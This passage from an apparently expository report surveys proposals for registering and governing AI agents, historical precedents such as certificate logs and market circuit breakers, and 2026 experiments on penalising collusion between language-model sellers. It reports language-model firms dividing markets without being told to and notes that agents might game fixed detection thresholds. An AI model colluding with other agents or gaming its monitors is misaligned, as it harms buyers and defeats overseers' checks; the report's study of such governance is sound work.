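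The law could also require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. The hotel chain would then face a penalty if its agent bought lamps from an unregistered sales agent. If the authority removed an agent from the register, that agent would lose its business because customers would have to refuse it, and the government would not need to police every sale.

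Hadfield leaves it to legislatures to decide who pays when an agent causes harm. They could make the agent's user or the developer of its underlying model strictly liable, and the register would then have to link each agent to that person or company. They could also let people sue the agent itself, which would then need assets or insurance to pay their claims.

The detailed rules would come from what Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call regulatory markets. A government sets the outcome it wants and licenses competing private firms to turn that outcome into technical requirements. Each AI company chooses one of these firms as its regulator, and a firm keeps its licence only if its methods achieve the outcome. In the lamp market, a government might require that sales agents not push prices above competitive levels, and the licensed firms would have to work out how to test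 for that.

The August 2026 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, which came out of a workshop of 25 specialists, is lighter and needs no new law or government body. An agent registers with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier, which lets the registry trace the agent to its principal without naming the principal in every transaction. A buyer may ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for details such as the agent's spending authority. A neutral party can hold the sensitive data and release it through legal process if the agent causes harm.

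Optional checking makes the lighter version easier to start, but it weakens revocation. A struck-off sales agent can keep selling to every buyer who does not check. Revocation would work only if nearly all buyers routinely checked, or if platforms and insurers required them to.

Both proposals rest on arguments about design rather than evidence from a trial. Hadfield notes that a parallel register of AI models would probably require a new technical way for buyers to verify registration continuously, perhaps each time they call a model. A register of agents would face the same problem with far more entries, many of them short-lived.

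### Law that runs inside the agent's software

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, puts much more of the law into software. A company registers each agent with a registry independent of everyone who builds or runs agents. The entry must link the agent to an identified legal person. Anyone can look up the agent, but the registrar discloses the person's identity only as the law provides.

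The agent's powers come from "smart legal instruments", documents that exist both in ordinary legal language and as code. One is the agent's mandate from its principal. Another is the "relationship contract" between two firms whose agents deal with each other. These documents can also refer to legislation, so that the software applies the law in force at the moment the agent acts. An order for lamps would go through four steps:

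1. The purchasing agent prepares an order for $60,000.
2. A plug-in called a legal interlock compares the order with the mandate and the relationship contract. It can allow the order, deny it or refer it to a person. If the mandate stops at $50,000, the order goes to a manager.
3. The supplier's interlock checks the deal against the same contract.
4. Both interlocks send signed records of their verdicts to a shared service, which compares them. If the verdicts differ, the service records the mismatch against both firms, and their contract determines what happens next.

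For most actions, the comparison in step 4 happens after the agents have acted. But for types of action that the firms designate in advance, neither agent can proceed until each interlock has supplied its part of a joint credential.

Blocking an order at step 2 is an example of regimentation, which makes a forbidden action technically impossible. Hadfield's proposal relies on enforcement, which leaves the action possible but detects and penalizes it. Regimentation prevents harm, but only where somebody has anticipated it and written a rule against it. As Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, the results are only as good as the drafting. If the relationship contract specifies only "standard plugs", both interlocks will approve the wrong lamps.

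Under AULA, every obligation falls on a legal person, and the relationship contract divides losses between the firms. A hotel guest who trips in the dark is not a party to that contract and would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Blycha and colleagues think the most significant legal question the architecture leaves open is how such contracts interact with the rest of liability law.

When an agent's authority is revoked, the "control plane", the system that holds each agent's current legal status, sends the revocation to the interlocks and cancels any permissions the agent has passed on to subagents. An agent that loses contact with its principal also eventually loses its authority, because its credential expires. It is less clear who should operate the control plane. Blycha and colleagues have not settled whether the registrar must be independent of the operator. When two firms use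 different control planes, they have to specify in their contract which one decides shared questions, and that choice could favour one side or one country.

Blycha and colleagues say that much of AULA is still untested. They describe their statements that it prevents certain failures "by construction" as design claims, which need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. For example, two colluding firms could pass the comparison by submitting matching records. The researchers have yet to report how much delay the interlock adds to each action. Supercomputer simulations are comparing the harm that agents cause with and without AULA. The results, which are not yet out, should also show how the benefit depends on the share of participants who register.

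### Authority without a central registrar

Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, doubt that top-down rules can keep up with agents, and want to preserve several sources of authority. Each agent would carry a "soulbound" identity, a credential that nobody can transfer to another agent. This is meant to stop an owner from keeping an agent's skills and money while discarding its bad record, as people sometimes do with shell companies. The ban on transfers works only if issuers also link each copy of an agent to its original.

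Four further layers build on this identity. Machine-readable rules would limit what an agent may do. Disputes would go to decentralised arbitration modelled partly on Kleros, a blockchain-based service. Disclosure, audits and insurance would give firms reasons to behave well. An agent's record would carry over from one platform to the next. If arbitrators found against the lamp supplier's agent, the operators of a second marketplace would know about the ruling. Someone would still need the power to collect the money if the supplier refused to pay.

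Chaffer and colleagues note that existing doctrines can still hold the principal liable, for example for choosing or supervising an agent negligently. They would also treat the agent as a legal person for practical purposes. Their model is maritime law, under which a ship itself can be held liable when its owners are distant or unknown. An agent would need its credential to enter regulated settings, so revoking the credential would exclude it from those settings but would not stop it from trading elsewhere.

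The proposal is a conceptual framework based on stated assumptions about how agents will develop. Chaffer and colleagues say that agents can hold such identities "in principle and in current technical demonstrations", but that is far from showing that the five layers work together.

| | Hadfield's register | AULA | Distributed legal infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the register | A public authority | An independent registrar, run or accredited by government | No single body |
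| Who pays for harm | Legislatures choose: user, developer or the agent itself | The registered legal person; contracts divide losses between firms | The principal under existing law, possibly also the agent |
| Who judges disputes | Courts | The contract's terms first, then courts | Decentralised arbitrators |
| Who can revoke an agent | The public authority | The control plane, whose operator is not settled | Those who control access to regulated settings |
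| What remains untested | Continuous checks of registration | Security, speed and effect on harm | The combined framework |

### Could the agent itself be liable?

Legal personhood for agents has moved from theory into proposed legislation. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei for companies that people own but agents run, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, starts from the difficulty of identifying which AI is responsible for an act when agents can merge, split and dissolve at machine speed. The law addressed a similar problem with large enterprises by creating the corporation, which has a registered name and assets and can be sued.

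The assets are the difficult part. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that a court would need to be able to seize property held in the agent's own name. Otherwise the lamp supplier could put its sales agent into a company with $500 in the bank, and the hotel chain could collect only $500 if it won in court. Hadfield and colleagues also worry that owners could use personhood to offload their own liability. They doubt that accountability requires personhood, since existing law can already reach the people and companies behind agents.

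### What existing law covers and misses

Courts have sometimes handled disputes over AI systems without new legal entities. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, a case cited by Blycha and colleagues. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other alleged incidents, is testing how strong an AI company's safeguards must be. In both cases the claimant knew whom to sue. Governments have also begun to write guidance for agents, starting with the framework Singapore launched in January 2026, which Srinivasan describes as the first of its kind.

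The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious law in this area, and Gardhouse and colleagues examined how well it fits agents. The Act covers most agents as "AI systems", but its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems intended for eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of regulated products. An agent that only buys lamps would probably not count as high-risk. A general-purpose agent might, because draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat such systems as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

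The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk, and mentions agent identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring among possible safeguards. But the code is voluntary, and even a developer that signs it need not adopt these particular safeguards.

The Act also divides responsibility in ways that suit agents poorly. If the lamp supplier built a high-risk agent on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the agent while the AI Office supervised the model. The company that runs a tool the agent relies on, such as a currency converter, might fall outside the Act's main categories. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the firms that use those systems to carry out the recommended oversight measures.

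Similar problems affect incident reports. A provider must report a serious incident once it can establish a causal link to its system, which is hard when the model, the tools and the other agents belong to different companies. The provider must then investigate, but the Act does not specifically require it to report what it finds. The Act also gives individuals no right to sue, although they may have claims under other EU laws.

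Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing interactions between agents requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no single company can obtain. They suggest that, as a first step, the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already have to submit. Pooling would help reveal patterns across many filings, but most filings are made before a system's release, so they would contain little information about what agents do to one another afterwards.

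### Gaps that no single organisation can close

In a federated setting such as the lamp marketplace, the members can at least agree to give the operator powers that none of them has alone. But a supplier that profits from tacit collusion has little reason to vote for price monitoring.

Reid and colleagues find a deeper problem in open environments, which they call the "absence of convening authority". Nobody has the standing to set rules for all the agents there, and systems that people join voluntarily will always leave some agents out. Reid and colleagues identify several gaps that follow from this, some of which Blycha and colleagues restate in comparing them with AULA:

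- **Identity.** No party has the standing to issue and revoke IDs across an open population of agents. The fake lamp seller from the previous section can therefore avoid revocation by never registering.
- **Emergency stops.** Operators have no forum in which to agree when to halt agents across several platforms or how to undo the damage. An operator that triggers a halt also has unclear legal cover, so it might hesitate for fear that honest sellers would sue over lost business.
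- **Reputation.** A useful score must resist Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, and must not give too much weight to praise. No deployed system does both, and building one would take an agreement between platforms that no operator can impose. Project NANDA at MIT is assembling a shared registry with reputation signals, but if those signals come from agents' reports about one another, nobody is responsible for the accuracy of the resulting score.
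- **Shared tools.** A purchasing agent might pick a product-comparison tool from a public directory and receive skewed results, with no review board to remove the tool and nowhere to seek redress. In one study of tools for the Model Context Protocol, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, so other agents may increasingly stock these directories.

Reid and colleagues also leave it to legal scholars and regulators to decide whether existing legal doctrines extend to what agents do on people's behalf, and they make no policy recommendations.

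AULA would address some of these problems among registered agents. For example, a revocation could reach every interlock without a central operator that has special access to all of them. But Blycha and colleagues judge that AULA protects against false reputations only within the registered population. A firm can refuse to deal with anyone outside it. The firm can also take part in the standards bodies and government consultations that shape the shared systems, which Reid and colleagues count among the few ways it can influence risks outside its own organisation.

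## Has comparable infrastructure been built before?

Several of the gaps in the previous section resemble problems people have faced before. Websites had to prove their identity to strangers, stock exchanges needed a way to stop trading in several markets at once, and network operators had to know who was entitled to use which internet addresses. Researchers also built marketplaces that enforced rules on other people's software, long before today's agents existed. All four efforts produced working systems. One came into general use within a year of the crisis that prompted it, another took more than twenty years, and a third was never widely adopted.

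### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution is a software environment that sets and applies rules for the agents that enter it, much as an auction house does for bidders. A research institute near Barcelona began developing the idea in the mid-1990s. The agents of that period were conventional programs with hand-written strategies, but they posed a problem that today's AI agents also pose. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) assumed that different people would write the agents, that each agent would pursue its own interests, and that some would be fraudulent.

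A designer specified the rules with one of the researchers' tools, ISLANDER, and another, AMELI, ran the institution according to them. The rules first defined roles, such as buyer and seller. The institution reserved staff roles, such as auctioneer, for its own agents.

Activity took place in scenes, which were meetings with a fixed protocol. The lamp marketplace might have one scene for admitting firms, another for negotiating and a third for payment. Each scene was a graph of states, and each arrow between two states was labelled with a type of message or a time limit. While a quotation was open, for example, the purchasing agent might be able to accept it, reject it or make a counter-offer, and any other message would be invalid. A second graph determined which scenes an agent in each role could enter next.

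The agents never contacted each other directly. A message passed through AMELI in four steps:

1. The agent sends the message to its governor, a program that AMELI assigns to each participant.
2. The governor forwards it to the program that manages the scene.
3. The scene manager checks whether the rules permit that message from that role at that moment.
4. If they do, the scene manager passes it to the recipients' governors and updates the state of the scene. If not, the sender learns that the action failed, and the message goes no further.

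In one demonstration, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at €18, and the scene manager rejected the bid. AMELI did not need access to BIGWire's reasons for making it. AMELI required only that an agent could open a communication channel, so the agent's owner could write it in any language and keep its strategy secret.

Blocking a message in this way is regimentation. It works for an invalid bid, but no filter can make a buyer pay. For such cases, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, added enforcement. They assumed that the institution could neither see nor control an agent's internal state, so it had to detect violations from observable behaviour. In simplified notation, a rule against late payment in the lamp market would be:

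accepted(buyer, order) ∧ time > deadline ∧ ¬paid(buyer, order) ⇒ violation

A second rule obliges one of the institution's own agents to respond. For example, an agent that smokes where smoking is illegal loses 50 credits. Another rule can detect an enforcer that fails to impose the penalty.

Writing such rules forces the designer to be specific. The designer must turn "The buyer must pay" into a particular message in a particular scene, with a deadline, because without one the buyer could always pay later and would never violate the obligation. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes how ISLANDER could check a finished rulebook for certain mistakes by testing whether agents could reach every scene open to their role, leave the institution from any scene and fulfil every obligation.

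Those checks could not guarantee that the required agents would be present. In *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions*, Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu describe deadlocks in which an agent waited in a scene for a staff agent that was busy elsewhere. The platform could not force an agent to move or act, so they proposed a dispatcher that would invite available agents and create new ones if necessary.

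*MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) connected an electronic institution to real fish auctions at Tarragona and Vilanova in a pilot funded by the European Union. In these auctions, the price drops four times a second until somebody bids. Because messages from a distant machine might arrive too late, a buyer's agent set its maximum price in advance, and a simple staff agent on the auction house's own computers placed the bid. In one run, an agent with a limit of €12.50 bought three boxes of sardines at €12.40.

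MASFIT worked within institutions that already had authority. Each auction house decided which human buyers to register, and only registered buyers could have agents bid for them. The agents received the same information as the people in the hall, and the auctions otherwise ran as before. Buyers had a reason to take part, because they could bid in two towns without sending a representative to either. Cuni and colleagues reported in 2004 that the system was entering commercial use.

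The approach was not adopted more broadly. *Application Domains*, a survey by Padget, Aldewereld and colleagues, traces it to a 1996 fish market application and lists later ones for electricity trading, water rights and hotel management. Many were simulations or research projects, and some two decades after the first, the survey still lists industry uptake as an open issue. Weak demand is a likely explanation. Few companies at the time had autonomous software that needed to deal with strangers' software, so few had a reason to pay for a formal rulebook. One project in the survey found that businesses accepted automated monitoring of contracts more easily than automated negotiation.

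Demand is now growing, and recent experiments in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) and *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) place language models inside similar institutions. But the older systems had two advantages that a market of language-model agents lacks. Their agents used a small, fixed vocabulary, whereas today's can put a misleading claim about plugs into a valid quotation. Arcos and colleagues also limited their method to participants willing to follow shared conventions, and it did not cover anything that happened outside the institution, such as two lamp suppliers' agents agreeing on prices by email.

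### Web certificates and their public logs

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Netscape built this system into its browser in the mid-1990s so that people could shop online.

The design had a serious weakness because a browser trusted dozens of authorities, and any of them could issue a certificate for any site. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated for the Dutch government, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran, had probably received the false Google certificate. DigiNotar had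 noticed the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. The attack became public in late August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

Google engineers designed a system of public logs for website certificates, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log and receives a signed promise that the certificate will appear there. Browsers can reject any certificate without these promises. Google can watch the logs for certificates issued in its name that it never requested.

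The system does not rely on the log's operator being honest. The log combines the cryptographic fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that fingerprint. Proving that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one takes only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

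Logging is a form of enforcement because it makes false certificates visible, so that others can revoke them and punish the authorities that issued them. It does not stop an authority from issuing one. In 2015, the logs revealed that a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's site without permission. Further failures came to light, and by late 2018 Chrome no longer trusted certificates from Symantec's old system.

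Certificate authorities had little commercial reason to publish evidence of their own mistakes, so browser makers forced them to. Chrome required logging for one premium class of certificate from 2015 and for all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed that October, and desktop Firefox in 2025. Logging became general practice about five years after the specification, largely because Google, which designed the logs, also made the most popular browser.

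Certificates spread more slowly because site owners had to pay for them and install them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began issuing free certificates automatically at the end of 2015. The share of pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020, according to its figures. Browser makers were also starting to label unencrypted sites as "not secure", so free certificates explain only part of the increase.

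Two differences limit what this history implies for agents. First, a certificate authority can test in seconds whether an applicant controls a web address, for instance by asking them to place a code on the site, but an agent's honesty is much harder to certify. Second, almost everyone reaches the web through a handful of browsers, which gives browser makers enormous leverage. Agents can reach each other through many protocols and platforms, and none yet has comparable power to exclude agents without an ID.

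### Stock-market circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by 22.6%. Falling prices for shares in New York and futures contracts in Chicago drove each other down, but the two markets had different regulators and no common procedure for halting trade. The *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms* (1988) concluded that they were in effect one market. It recommended coordinated trading halts and a single agency to settle issues that affected both.

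The exchanges had rules for halting trading in place by October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash. A fall of 250 points in the Dow, about 12% at the time, would halt trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points would halt it for two hours. The existing regulators and a few exchanges already had the power to stop trading, and the crash gave them a reason to coordinate its use, without Congress creating a new super-regulator.

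The thresholds proved harder to get right. Because they were set in points, they became stricter as the market rose. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall triggered a half-hour halt, although this was only about 4.5% of the index. After trading resumed, prices fell to the next threshold in less than half an hour, and the market closed early. The following year, exchanges changed the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

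The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did not reach the new levels, though the Dow fell by about 9% before recovering most of the loss within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the two US market regulators, describes how a separate safeguard in Chicago paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and the contract's price began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from recent values.

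Regulators then approved limits on how far individual shares could move, and from 2013 they lowered the market-wide thresholds to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in a broader index, the S&P 500. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. China introduced thresholds of 5% and 7% in January 2016. They closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended them that week. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them.

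An agent marketplace could copy the procedure but would struggle to find an equivalent of the index. A share index is a single public number whose fall is closely related to the harm a halt is meant to limit. No single number measures the comparable harm for agents that buy lamps, book freight and answer complaints. A trading halt also leaves investors holding the shares they already had, whereas an agent stopped halfway through a purchase may have paid the deposit without confirming the delivery. Above all, regulators can order US exchanges to stop trading, but operators of agents on the open internet have no common regulator with that power.

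### Security for internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to announce which addresses they can reach. In its original form, BGP does not check whether these announcements are true. In February 2008, Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to some of the site's addresses. The announcement spread abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

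By then a solution had existed for eight years. Kent, Lynn and Seo published *Secure Border Gateway Protocol* in 2000, and their team built a prototype. Each network would sign the announcements it passed on, so the recipient could verify the owner of the addresses and every network along the path. This required routers to do much more computation, and the benefits depended on long chains of networks adopting it.

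Engineers later separated out the easier half of the problem, which was checking whether a network is allowed to announce a block of internet addresses. Five regional registries already allocated these addresses, so they could also certify who held them. The holder of a block signs a record naming the network allowed to announce it, and other networks can reject any announcement that contradicts the record. The registries began offering this service in 2011, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body that traditionally values working implementations, began publishing the core standards in 2012.

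Adoption was still slow. A signed record protects its owner only if other networks check it. A network that checks bears the expense and may cut its own customers off from a legitimate site because of a clerical error, while much of the benefit goes to others. Adoption sped up once large operators started checking. AT&T, for example, began rejecting invalid routes from other networks in 2019. In May 2024, 24 years after the first complete design, NIST's monitoring showed that signed records covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems.

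The records catch many accidental mistakes, such as the one that cut off YouTube, but not an attacker who invents a false path that ends at the legitimate network. BGPsec, a standard published in 2017, addresses this harder problem, but hardly any networks use it. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) had already given a reason. In its simulations, signing paths added little protection beyond checking the owners of addresses while many networks still used the old protocol.

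Concerns about authority also caused some delay. *Lowering Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (Yoo and Wishnick, 2019) describes how the North American registry's legal terms discouraged networks from using its records. Some operators also worried that a registry, or a court with power over it, could take a network offline by revoking its certificate.

Agents would be harder to register than networks. A network has a known operator and usually lasts for years, while a firm can create a thousand agents and delete them within hours. The registries had also spent years allocating addresses before they certified anything, so most operators accepted their records as the starting point. Nobody yet has a similar record of who is entitled to run which agent.

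### Which obstacle dominated?

| Precedent | First working version | Wide use | Main obstacle | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic institutions | 1996 | Not reached | Incentives: few firms needed rules for outside agents | In the pilot, auction houses that could decide who was allowed to bid |
| Public certificate logs | 2013 | 2018 | Incentives: authorities gained little from exposing their errors | Browser makers that could reject unlogged certificates |
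| Market circuit breakers | 1988 | 1988 | Authority before the crash, then engineering: setting thresholds | A crisis, and regulators with power over the exchanges |
| Routing security | 2000 for signed paths, 2011 for signed address records | 2024 for address records, not reached for signed paths | Incentives: each network's benefit depended on the others | A simpler design, and large networks that enforced it |

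Engineering was not the main cause of delay in any of the four cases, partly because the precedents were chosen from efforts that had working designs. Efforts that failed at the design stage leave fewer records. Engineering choices also affected the other obstacles. For example, engineers chose to check only who owned an address, which gave up some security but made adoption worthwhile for a network even before its neighbours joined.

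The quickest reforms depended on someone who could exclude anyone who refused to comply. A browser maker could reject a certificate, and a regulator could require an exchange to halt trading. The operator of the lamp marketplace has similar power over its members. An open network of agents looks more like internet routing, where each operator decides for itself whether to comply.

A crisis can speed up adoption, but only if someone is able to act on it. The 1987 crash led to coordinated trading halts within a year, and the DigiNotar attack led to compulsory logging within seven years. The YouTube outage was also widely publicised and had a known technical remedy, but signed records did not cover half of IPv4 routes until 16 years later.

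## What have prototypes shown in experiments?

The precedents governed people, companies and conventional software, but researchers have also tested rules on interacting AI agents, or on simpler programs standing in for them. In 2026, they published results from four prototypes. One tested whether penalties can stop two firms from dividing a market, and another measured the overhead of governance. In the third, the agents wrote their own laws, and in the fourth, researchers deliberately damaged the agents to see whether the rules still held. A fifth project, the most ambitious, has published a detailed design but no results.

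### Penalties in a market with two sellers

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two goods. In every round, each firm chooses how much of each good to make, and a good's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises (Cournot competition). The firms cannot exchange messages, but each sees recent quantities, prices and profits and keeps notes from round to round. In an earlier study of this kind of market, agents divided the goods between themselves without being told to.

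An invented example shows why they might. Suppose the two lamp suppliers can both make desk lamps and floor lamps. Each type sells for $100 minus $1 for every lamp of that type the two firms make, and every lamp costs $10 to make. If the firms compete in both markets, each ends up making 30 lamps of each type, because at that point neither can gain by changing its own quantity. If they split the markets, each makes 45 lamps of a single type, which is the most profitable quantity.

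| | Compete in both markets | Split the markets |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm makes | 30 desk lamps and 30 floor lamps | 45 lamps of one type |
| Price per lamp | 100 − 60 = $40 | 100 − 45 = $55 |
| Profit per lamp | $30 | $45 |
| Each firm's profit | 60 × $30 = $1,800 | 45 × $45 = $2,025 |

Splitting the markets earns each firm an extra $225 a round, and buyers pay $15 more per lamp. To deter it, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the extra profit:

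p × S ≥ 225

Here p is the chance that a colluding firm is penalised, and S is the size of the penalty. If the marketplace catches half of all collusion, a penalty of $450 is enough. If it catches only a tenth, the penalty has to be $2,250, which is more than a colluding firm earns in the whole round. The inequality describes a firm that calculates and maximises its profit. A language model may not respond to penalties in that way, so this has to be tested by experiment.

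Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote their rules as a public graph, much as the designers of electronic institutions did. Each firm starts in a state called "active". Evidence of collusion can move it to "warning", then to "fined" and finally to "suspended", and other paths lead back to good standing. The system publishes the graph and its penalties before the first round, and can then impose only the penalties listed there. Each round, it works as follows:

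1. A detector called the Oracle turns market data into cases. It applies fixed thresholds to four warning signs: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying unusually close together, one firm dominating a good, and a firm concentrating on one good. It does not use a language model.
2. A program included in the published rules matches each case, and the firm's current state, to a move on the graph.
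3. The Controller confirms that the graph allows the move and applies the penalty. Fines rise from 35% of the firm's profit for the round to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm has to stop production for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A log records the case, the evidence and the penalty. It accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

Both firms also receive a notice each round with their current status and advice on how to improve it. Unless a firm is suspended, the system never changes the quantities it chooses. This is enforcement rather than regimentation, so its success depends on how the firms react. In the lamp example, a first fine of 35% would cost a colluding supplier about $709, enough to deter it if the chance of a fine is at least 32%.

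The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions prohibited coordinating output, dividing markets and restricting production, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions, but violations carried no penalty. In the third, the graph applied. The experiment used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six configurations. Each configuration had 15 runs per regime, so each regime had 90 runs.

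To measure collusion, the researchers compared each run with the outcome they had calculated for firms that compete. They looked at how far one firm dominated the market for each good and how far each firm specialised, then graded the run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Public graph with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
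| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced the average collusion grade in all six configurations. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce it. With the prohibition, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Only adding "do not collude" to a marketplace's terms of service is therefore unlikely to help much, at least with 2025 models like these.

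Across the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Only nine runs passed without any action against a firm. The published rules did not fully deter collusion, or there would have been few fines. Many firms began to collude, received penalties and then partly changed course.

It is less clear which part of the system changed their behaviour. The notices told firms to "diversify across commodities", which is close to instructing them to produce the outcome the researchers were measuring. The written prohibition also mentioned market division, but its text never changed, whereas the notices were based on each firm's record and advised it on what to do next. No regime sent the notices without the fines, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of repeated, specific advice.

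The researchers also graded collusion by dominance and specialisation, the same two measures the Oracle monitors. The result therefore shows that firms did less of what the system penalised, which they could do without competing. In the lamp example, the suppliers could stop splitting the markets and both make an average of 22.5 lamps of each type. Buyers would still pay $55 and each firm would still earn $2,025, but neither firm would specialise or dominate a market. The Oracle might flag the two firms' quantities as too similar, but two equally efficient suppliers that competed honestly would also make equal quantities.

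Profits fell by about 16% under the graph, which suggests the firms did not fully replace one form of collusion with another. But fines may account for part of that drop, so the drop does not measure how much buyers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. They also leave markets with more than two firms, and firms that can talk to each other, to later work.

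### What governance costs

Rules can also suppress useful activity. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that strict governance cut welfare by over 40% in a simulated economy without improving safety. If this result held generally, it would be a serious argument against building much of this infrastructure.

In the SWARM simulator, agents propose interactions to one another, some beneficial and some harmful. It is often impossible to tell directly on a real platform which are which, so SWARM estimates the probability that each interaction is beneficial, using signs such as progress on the task and how often work had to be redone. The economy's "toxicity" is the average probability of harm across all accepted interactions, so an interaction that is 60% likely to be beneficial counts as 40% harmful. "Welfare" is, in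 effect, the total of the agents' payoffs.

The baseline scenario had no governance. The strict one had a 10% transaction tax, random audits of a quarter of interactions, reputations that faded over time, and a circuit breaker that froze any agent whose toxicity passed 0.35. Welfare was 40.2% lower under strict governance, and toxicity was the same. However, the scenarios also differed in ways other than their rules.

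| | Baseline | Strict governance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harm to the wider system | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Welfare | 181.38 | 108.50 |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The strict scenario had an extra opportunistic agent and an adversarial one designed to cause harm. Equal toxicity could therefore mean that the rules achieved nothing, or that they offset the effect of a worse mix of agents. The published results don't include the run needed to tell which, with the strict scenario's agents and payoffs but every rule switched off.

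Aiersilan and Savitt's other tests are more informative because they changed one rule at a time. These tests appear to use the strict scenario, since the results at that scenario's settings match its results exactly. With a very permissive circuit-breaker threshold of 0.80, toxicity was 0.327 and welfare was 147. Tightening the threshold to 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8%, to 0.300, and welfare by about 26%, to 108.5. Tightening it further, to 0.20, raised toxicity to 0.335 and reduced welfare to 38.

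Removing the transaction tax raised welfare to 136 and slightly reduced toxicity, so in this economy the tax made both measures worse. Audits made almost no difference to either. The headline result combines the tax's effects with those of the circuit breaker, which improved safety somewhat but greatly reduced welfare, so it is a poor guide to either rule.

The agents in the main runs were also scripted. Most followed fixed patterns of behaviour, so a tax or an audit reduced their payoff without changing what they did. The clearest example is a test that charged agents for the harm they caused. As the charge rose from zero to the full amount, welfare fell from 262 to −67 and toxicity did not change. The harm stayed the same throughout, but the welfare figure included it only when the agents had to pay for it. In a separate simulation where agents could become more selective about which interactions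 they accepted, the same kind of charge was accompanied by a 34% fall in toxicity and a large recovery in welfare.

Aiersilan and Savitt also tried SWARM on language models, but only in small companion studies. In one, GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 chances to trade in a market with deceptive participants. These studies suggest that the simulator can score the behaviour of language-model agents, but they do not show how such agents respond to taxes, audits and freezes.

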